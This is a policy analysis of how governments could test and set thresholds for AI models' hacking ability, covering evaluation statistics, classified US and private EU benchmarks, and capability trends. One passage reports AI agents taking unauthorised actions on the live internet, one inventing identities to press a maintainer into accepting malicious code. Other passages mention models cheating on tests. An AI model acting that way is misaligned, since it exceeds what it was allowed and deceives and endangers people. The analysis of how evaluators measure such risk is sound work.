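Evaluators still have to limit the token budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is close to what a criminal would want to know. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, so if ten attempts at $50 each produce two successes, each success costs $250. Cost per success normally falls as the budget grows, then rises once the model is spending tokens on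 attempts it has already ruined.

Results are also harder to compare when models are given tools that affect their performance. AISI and Irregular gave the models they tested software that condensed the history of a long attempt so the models could keep working, but could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from it. The International Network recommends scoring all models in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt the instructions to each model when they want its best performance. It also tells evaluators to adjust the set-up on one group of tasks and report results from another, because they may otherwise keep adjusting until the model passes the tasks they report. A regulator with only one simulated network cannot do this because it has no second group of tasks.

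Finally, a score depends on which tasks it covers and how it combines repeated attempts. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges (91%) at least once. On CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks, it averaged 59%. On real systems, it solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of those labelled medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. A developer that wanted to stay below a 50% cut-off could truthfully report the result for medium challenges. The model also solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to its success rate.

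### Safeguards and defenders

To measure the most a model can do, AISI switches off the developer's filters against cyber misuse and gives the model internet access. AISI says this setup does not reflect how the public gets these models. The difference can be very large. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's best-protected network in every completed run with its safeguards off, but refused more than 90% of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's tests with them on.

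Testing without safeguards is better for a rule about capability, since users may get past the safeguards and thieves may copy the model. It is almost the only realistic choice for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove many of the safeguards. But a regulator deciding whether a company may sell access to a model also needs to know how well the safeguards work, which requires a second test with its own score.

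Most simulated networks also have no one trying to stop the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC pointed out that even the December results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests in which a second AI model defended the network. The attackers succeeded less often, but the quality of the defence varied from run to run, so a single run provides little evidence. In one scenario, a small defending model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones it was meant to protect, and focused on Windows techniques while the attacker used Linux tools. The attacker still took over no machines, the same result as when Claude Opus 4.6 defended. The small model may have helped in some other way, but a failed attack does not by itself show that a defence works. An evaluator would need to repeat the attack many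 times with and without the defender.

### What ten attempts can establish

Even with an agreed protocol, luck affects the result. In AISI's tests of The Last Ones, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference, so these results don't establish that the model's underlying success rate doubled from 30% to 60%.

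Success rates measured over 10 attempts are uncertain. For 3 successes, the exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65%, and for 6 successes it is about 26% to 88%. The lower end is the true success rate at which a model would get at least that many successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would get that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the true rate stays the same.

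The two intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't prove the versions were equally good. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, their results would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. AISI had other evidence that the later version was better, because that version also completed an industrial network that the earlier one had not.

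Suppose a law covers models with a success rate of at least 50%. Both intervals include 50%, so officials could not tell from either result whether the model is covered. With ten attempts, the interval includes 50% unless the model succeeds at least 9 times or at most once. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts give a lower limit of about 72%, so officials could be confident that it was above the cut-off on that network.

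More attempts narrow the interval slowly. Even 60 successes in 100 attempts give a range from just under 50% to about 70%. According to Help Net Security, a typical run on the December network cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so 100 runs would cost roughly $43,000. A government can afford that for a model that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It can also save money by running more tests only where the result is still uncertain. AISI has published a tool that does this and stops testing where the estimate is precise enough.

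A hundred attempts on one network are still weak evidence of how a model would perform on others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar items the benchmark is meant to represent. Their statistical models also estimate how much of the variation comes from some items being harder than others. A regulator usually wants to know about the wider set, so testing a model on ten different networks may be more useful than making ten more attempts on the same one.

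### What a hacking score would have to predict

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. External validity is whether its results hold outside the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to show external validity, but a hacking score doesn't show it by itself.

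If the concept is "able to greatly assist serious cyberattacks", a valid test should predict what attackers achieve with the model. If one model scores higher than another, the same attackers should succeed more often with the higher-scoring model, reach better-defended targets, or spend less money. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a capability test identifies a hazard but only partly estimates how often it will lead to an attack. Practical constraints may stop attackers from using an ability, and some abilities do far more damage than others.

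Little evidence connects scores to real attacks, and some of it suggests that tests of fully independent hacking miss a lot. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Yet when AISI tested seven models released up to February 2026, the best run completed only 22 of the 32 steps in a test called The Last Ones.

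A rule covering only models that could finish that network alone would probably have missed the models used in both campaigns. The attackers chose the targets and directed the work, so the models didn't need to do everything. But these are only two cases, and both accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used.

The connection between test scores and incidents would be hard to check even with a larger set of incidents. Developers restrict access to their most capable models, so those models may appear in few attacks because few criminals can get them. Investigators also miss some attacks and can't always tell which model an attacker used. A weak correlation between scores and incidents would therefore be little evidence that the tests are useless.

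GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's network and on all three of Irregular's groups of tests, although the scores differed greatly between tests. This consistent ranking suggests that the tests detect a real difference in ability. It supports using them to decide which of two models needs closer attention, but it doesn't show where a legal cut-off should be.

### Attempts at shared practice

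Governments have begun to write guidance on testing. In January 2026, CAISI announced draft voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting results in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network built on this draft in its July guide, where it asks evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, keep full records, report uncertainty and state whether safeguards were on.

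The July guide is useful, but it leaves out much of what a rule on hacking would need. Its scope excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices still apply to agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest. NIST's August draft instead offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations, according to ANSI (2026). This should help a company test a model for its own purposes, but companies that design their own tests will not necessarily get comparable scores.

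In June the National Academies called for shared frameworks, standards and facilities for evaluation. Their consultation also stressed that these models' outputs vary, so people must understand them as probabilities. A regulator who accepts this can't treat success or failure in one attempt as a fixed property of the model.

For now, a legislature that wants a usable score has to require a test protocol. For example, a law covering "models that score 50% on a cyber test" could specify that an agency will run a named version of the model 100 times, spread over at least ten undisclosed networks, with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The protocol would also have to specify the tools, the defences and how to treat cheating, and say whether the score itself or one end of its uncertainty interval has to reach 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but if the law leaves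 such conditions open, the developer can pick the ones that suit it.

### The two errors

A regulator can miss a dangerous model, or burden a harmless one along with the defenders who want to use it. Better tests can reduce both errors, but with a given test, reducing one usually increases the other.

Suppose officials apply the 50% cut-off to two models, testing each ten times. One has a true success rate of 60% and should be covered, while the other has a true rate of 20% and should not be. The table shows the chance that each model is covered under three ways of interpreting the same test results.

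| Evidence required | Successes needed in 10 attempts | Chance that the 60% model is covered | Chance that the 20% model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the rate is above 50% | 9 or more | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
| A score of at least 50% | 5 or more | 83% | 3% |
| Inability to rule out 50% | 2 or more | 99.8% | 62% |

A rule that requires confidence would almost always miss the more capable model. A more cautious rule, similar to OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard for Astra, would almost always cover that model, but it would also cover the weaker one more than half the time.

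Other parts of the test protocol also affect which models officials regulate. Larger budgets, better tools and disabled safeguards tend to raise scores, so officials miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones. Adding active defenders or counting cheating as failure tends to lower scores. Each of these choices can be reasonable, but a developer that wants to avoid regulation and an official who fears an attack will disagree about nearly all of them.

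Officials can make the trade-off explicit by estimating how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one, they should act whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty that follows. Requiring another hundred test runs is a small burden, so weak evidence can justify it, while keeping a model off the market for months calls for much stronger evidence. A single cut-off for both duties will therefore be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

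## Tests built by governments: the US classified benchmark and the EU's private evaluations

In June 2026 the US government set itself a two-month deadline to build a classified test of how well AI models hack, and to choose the level at which a model warrants official attention. The European Commission has put out a tender for evaluations that it will keep private. These tests could provide a threshold for hacking ability set by a public authority, which neither the laws nor the developers' policies do. But because the tests won't be public, anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong will find it hard to prove.

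### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, known as Executive Order 14409, gave three agencies 60 days from 2 June to do two jobs. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to build the test and set its threshold. They also had to design a voluntary framework, the terms on which developers can show the government models they haven't released. The process has five steps:

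1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that designation.
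4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that early access helps protect critical infrastructure.

The order expressly provides that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that objected to its designation would need to base its case on some other law.

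The order is less clear about who designates individual models. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the only determination mentioned before that phrase is the choice of threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the order as also making the director responsible for deciding which models meet the threshold. This reading is more practical because the order names nobody else to do it.

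The order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, although some press reports count them back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government's access could start on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, it would start on 1 April, a month after the partners had received the model.

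An earlier draft allowed 90 days. President Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, because he didn't want to weaken the US lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks argued that the shorter 30-day period lets developers take part without delaying releases. It also means the NSA needs its tests ready in advance, because 30 days is enough time to run existing tests but too short to build a network like AISI's December one.

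A designation can also help defenders, so it may mark a model as one they should have as well as one to handle carefully. The order directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for public agencies and for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

The order does not publicly define advanced cyber capabilities, set a penalty for not taking part or give a timetable for revising the threshold. But the agencies must "maintain" the benchmark, and they can change it without congressional approval.

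### What happened after the deadline

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement was about the framework, so it doesn't show that the NSA had finished the benchmark or chosen a threshold.

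The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would see the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework private.

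Officials also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This is a large gap because testing before release matters most for these models. Once people have downloaded one, the developer can't withdraw it as it could a model running on its own servers. Including open-weight models would still have done little about Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme.

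It is unclear which developers are taking part. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists all of them except Google among the companies at the August meeting. But attending a briefing doesn't show that a company has handed over an unreleased model. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but named no companies. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model as a customer, installing it on government systems or testing its security. Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the pre-release programme was running.

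The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

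Since then the administration has focused more on other measures. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a task force Trump set up on 4 October has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have internal standards in place by 31 January. These deadlines concern the companies' own controls, and none of the announced milestones is a score on a hacking test.

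No designation of a covered frontier model had become public by early December, though the NSA may have made some. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might not know whether its own model had been designated.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The order forbids mandatory licensing, but the government restricted two developers' models within weeks of issuing it. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

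The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events show the programme is voluntary "in name only", because a company that refuses a request can expect the treatment Anthropic received. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as a de facto licensing scheme in June. The Foundation's agreement matters because it doesn't share the Center's general opposition to Trump.

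According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the order could not have imposed mandatory licensing by itself, because that would need a new law or an existing statute that allows it. The order invokes no such statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose permits without one. Export controls rest on separate legal powers, so a developer deciding whether to decline the programme has to consider powers that the order does not mention.

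But the June restrictions are weak evidence about how the classified threshold works. Both came more than a month before the framework's deadline, so officials were probably judging each model individually. The restrictions show that the government can hold back a model without a defined threshold.

### The case for a secret test

Outsiders don't know which hacking tasks the NSA's test contains, how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it can use, whether its safeguards are off or how the agency counts cheating. They also don't know the threshold or how far above it a model has to score before the NSA is confident. A rule that keeps all of this secret needs to be justified, and there are some good reasons for the secrecy.

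One reason for governments to build their own tests is that models can learn the answers to published ones. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which makes tests for AI models, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test instead of the skill. He was promoting his company's chemistry benchmark, but OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench.

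Secrecy also keeps useful material away from attackers. A realistic test might include working exploits for unpatched flaws, and publishing it would give them to criminals. A thief could even use a list of the highest-scoring models to choose which one to steal. Secrecy makes cheating harder too, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving other dangerous skills intact.

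These reasons justify hiding the tasks, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the threshold and weaker still for hiding the framework. A government can publish the framework and the threshold while keeping the tasks secret. The NSA could, for example, announce that its threshold is taking over a defended company network in at least half of 100 attempts, without revealing how the network is built. A developer could then aim to score just below the threshold, but a regulator may accept that if the test covers the right skills.

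The framework deals with matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners, so an attacker would learn very little from its terms if they were published. The White House official who spoke to Axios said only that being unclassified doesn't mean the government will "broadcast" something to everyone, and didn't claim that publishing the terms would help attackers.

### The case against

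A secret test can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see that they depended heavily on how it counted cheating. If the NSA faced the same choice, outsiders would see at most the resulting label. The NSA's experts may well be better than those outside, but outsiders can't correct their mistakes without seeing the work.

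AISI's work shows that openness can expose faults in a test. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, Nextgov/FCW reports. One agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Other evaluators can now check their own set-ups for the same fault. A classified programme could have a similar accident and fix the cause without warning anyone else.

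Developers also need to know whether the NSA will designate their models, and Axios reports that they want to know early. A company that expects its next model to complete half of AISI's hardest attacks can't predict the NSA's decision from public information. It can ask the government only once there is a model to assess, and by then it may have promised customers a release date.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complains that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", Breaking Defense reports. His complaint is only partly right for unreleased models, because the NSA can't run a benchmark on a model it doesn't have. It could test the model after release as an ordinary customer, but the 30-day window would have passed and the developer's safeguards might hide some of the model's ability. So the agency's power to label a model in time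 depends a good deal on the developer's cooperation.

A more serious problem is that the NSA sets and applies the standard while having its own use for models that hack well. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A low threshold would give the agency early access to more models. This is a reason for an outside check, but it doesn't show that the NSA has misused its position.

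The choice of trusted partners gives officials further discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other. Commercial favouritism is more likely, because a model chosen for its hacking ability would be an unlikely campaign tool. With two months' early access to a model, a security company can find flaws and win customers that its competitors cannot.

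### Independent assessors

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a way to check the NSA's work without publishing it. The Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity.

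The proposal's main argument for these centres is that they don't depend on developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would therefore have no stake in whether a particular model is designated. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another layer of assessment would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time is probably a bigger problem than money. If the NSA tested a model for 25 of the 30 days, an assessor would have five days left to repeat any doubtful tests. Assessors could avoid this by examining the benchmark before any model arrives, and checking individual results only when they fall near the threshold.

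The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose and pay the centres that check the NSA's work. The centres could catch technical mistakes, such as a badly built network or a scoring error. They would be less well placed to object if the department set the threshold to serve its own interests, and the public would still not know what the threshold was.

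The proposal's second part would do more for openness. NIST, the US standards agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria to challenge the decision. The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to these criteria.

### The EU's private evaluations

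The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited bids to build tests under contracts worth €9.08 million in total. One lot covers cyber offence. For that lot, the office asked for risk models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm, as well as thresholds and evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission.

This would give officials a standard to compare with the tiers companies define under the Code of Practice. If a company set its top tier at "takes over a defended network in nine of ten attempts", the AI Office could use its own threshold to judge whether that was too lenient, and its own tools to check whether the model had reached it.

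A contractor's threshold would not bind anyone by itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the training-compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. A hacking threshold set this way would have to be public. A threshold kept inside the AI Office could still influence which companies the office investigates, and those companies might find that threshold as hard to predict as American developers find the NSA's.

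Outsiders can't check the EU's private tests either, and hiring contractors to build them can create a conflict of interest. Companies with the skills to build hacking tests often sell evaluations to AI developers too, as Irregular does to OpenAI. They may hesitate to design a test that makes a good customer's model look dangerous. The American proposal avoids this by using centres that take no money from developers, but the EU has fewer such centres.

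### What evaluators can compel

The difference in secrecy between the American and European tests is smaller than the difference in legal power behind them.

| Evaluator | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it set a threshold? | Legal effect of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, a classified one | The developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access |
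| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Only the Commission can make one binding | Duties to assess and reduce risks, backed by fines |
| UK AISI | No | No | None |
| The NIST centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | No | No | None |

The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when officials are investigating a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The US order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses the NSA, but it also gives the developer no similar way to challenge other government responses.

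AISI and the NIST centre depend on developers' consent. The NIST centre made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). So the government already had a working civilian test programme when it gave the central role to the NSA. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had disagreed about who should test models. Under the order, the agencies consult NIST's director as they build the benchmark and framework, but the director isn't among the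 officials the NSA must consult about the threshold.

These evaluators influence others mainly by publishing their findings. Public results can embarrass developers, alert customers to risks and give legislators evidence to cite. But in June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the NIST centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The instruction came amid growing concern about the misuse of such models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

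Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking it to let the centre keep publishing wherever possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public tests had exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The centre is still involved in some public work, including Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, but a company's chemistry benchmark is no substitute for the government's own results on hacking. If the centre published those results, outsiders could at least compare them with any designation the NSA announced.

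## How fast a threshold or a test goes out of date

Governments have taken between two months and more than five years to bring an AI rule into force. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every five to eight months. By the time officials can enforce a threshold for hacking ability, the best models will therefore probably be better at hacking than they were when the threshold was written.

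### How fast the models improve

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

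AISI gets these figures by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. It gives every model the same simple supporting software and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what all of them can do.

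The curve also rests on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling-time estimate from before Mythos Preview ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over t months with a doubling time of T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Over two years, that is a factor of 28 if the doubling time is 5.0 months and 58 if it is 4.1 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a figure for general software tasks from METR's data.

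| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5.5 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 18 times |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| METR's data, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 52 times |

The estimates all show that progress has sped up and that the horizon doubles in months rather than years, but they differ too much for anyone to plan a threshold two years ahead.

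The estimated doubling time also depends on the token budget, which adds to the uncertainty. AISI's trend for the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million, so a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget would correspond to about 2.9 months at the larger one.

AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and models still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the December test. After that test, AISI saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

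### How fast the rules arrive

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, with no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. At the rate Lyptus estimates for the years since 2019, the hacking horizon would have grown to about 86 times its original length in that period.

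The American measures have moved faster, partly because they are narrower. The table shows how much the hacking horizon would grow during each waiting period under AISI's two estimates.

| Rule | Waiting period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Entry into force (August 2024) to enforcement powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |
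| Illinois SB 315 | Signature (July 2026) to the start of yearly outside audits (2028) | 18 months | 4.8 times | 14 times |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature (December 2025) to taking effect (January 2027) | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Executive Order 14409 | Order (June 2026) to the deadline for the benchmark and framework (August 2026) | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

These delays do less damage than the last column suggests, because none of the three statutes includes a hacking score. Companies covered by the Illinois law will write their own thresholds and can update them before the first audit. A long delay would do much more damage to a law that fixed a level of ability in its text. If SB 315 had defined an exceptional model by the best model's horizon in July 2026, the best models would be able to do tasks 5 to 14 times as long by the time the auditors began work.

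The executive order has the shortest wait because it left the threshold to agencies instead of specifying one itself. But setting a threshold quickly doesn't keep it current. If the agencies chose a threshold in August 2026 and didn't revise it, by August 2028 it would be as old as one that a legislature chose on the same day.

A hacking threshold can go out of date because models become too capable for the test behind it, because it comes to cover ordinary models, or because the ability spreads to cheap or freely downloadable models. These problems need different fixes, and one can occur without the others.

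### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If its longest task takes a person H hours, and the best model's horizon is now h hours and doubles every T months, the horizon will reach the longest task in T × log2(H/h) months. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from h to H.

The longest task in AISI's set of hacking tasks takes 12 hours. In July, AISI put the leading models' 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, so the horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach 12 hours. The test would then go out of date in 21 months, around April 2028, if the horizon doubles every 8 months, or in 12 months, in July 2027, if it doubles every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens per task, AISI put the horizon at roughly 14 hours, so the test was already out of date for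 models given that many tokens.

Even the earlier of those dates is too optimistic, because Mythos Preview was already solving all the longest tasks in May 2026. The formula wrongly assumes that tasks get steadily harder for a model as they get longer for a person. Failures on some shorter tasks therefore probably hold the estimated horizon down even when a model solves all the longest ones. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

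The calculation can also fail when capability jumps from one model to the next. Zero Energy, AISI's better-protected simulated network, went from too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to too easy for GPT-6 Astra, a change that a smooth curve can't predict. If progress slows, the test will stay useful for longer than the formula implies.

The calculation also has to include the time taken to build the test. If a test takes B months to build and has to last another L months, its longest task should take a person h × 2^((B+L)/T) hours. Suppose officials start from the 14-hour horizon, take five months to build the test, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and want to use it for two years. With a doubling time of 8 months, they need a task that takes an expert about 170 hours (a month's work). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they need one that takes about 1,000 hours (half a working year). Hardly anyone will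 pay several experts to spend six months each measuring the difficulty of one task. The 4.7 months is AISI's figure for the small token budget, so the task might need to be even longer.

ExploitBench, a published test, is now too easy to measure further progress by the strongest models. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws found after 2023 in Chrome's V8 engine, and it scores how far a model gets towards exploiting each one. When AISI and CAISI used it to evaluate Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. OpenAI later reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

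The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average over several models in a government test and the second is a developer's result for one model. But ExploitBench plainly can't measure improvement beyond Astra. It could not have shown the six-point lead that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber had over Astra on another exploit test, ExploitGym.

OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had seen some of the answers matters to a regulator because a perfect score can mean either that models have become very good at exploitation or that the answers have leaked. If models have become that good, the regulator is dealing with a dangerous model and needs a harder test. If the answers leaked, the test was misleading before any model reached 100%, and models that looked dangerous may not have been.

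AISI's token cap is one way to get more use out of a saturated test. A model that would solve every task with a large token budget still fails some with a small one, so evaluators can keep ranking models and plotting a trend. But the ranking is little guide to what an attacker with a bigger budget could do, and a legal threshold tied to the capped score would have the same weakness.

### When the threshold covers ordinary models

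A threshold can also go out of date while its test still works. In August 2026, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI was describing High as the level of its previous models. The rating no longer distinguished an exceptional model from the company's ordinary ones.

This doesn't make the High level wrong, because a model that could help cripple a hospital in February can still do so in August, however many rivals have caught up with it. But the number of models the rule covers changes, and so does the amount of work each one creates.

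Suppose an agency tests each model above its threshold for 30 days, which is the longest period of access in Executive Order 14409. One team could test two models a year in two months, but forty models a year would require 1,200 days of testing, more than three teams could complete even if they worked every day. The agency would then have to hire more testers, test each model less thoroughly, or raise the threshold.

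Raising the threshold makes sense if models at the old level no longer add much danger, for example because companies have fixed the kinds of flaw those models find. It makes less sense if the only reason is that officials have too many models to test. Officials can't tell which is the case from a hacking score, because it doesn't measure how well the targets have adapted.

### When the ability becomes cheap or free to download

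Restricting access to the strongest model works only as long as attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. In July 2026 AISI estimated this delay by comparing two open-weight models with the closed models that had led its tests earlier. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks the gap was wider, at nearly seven months for GLM-5.2.

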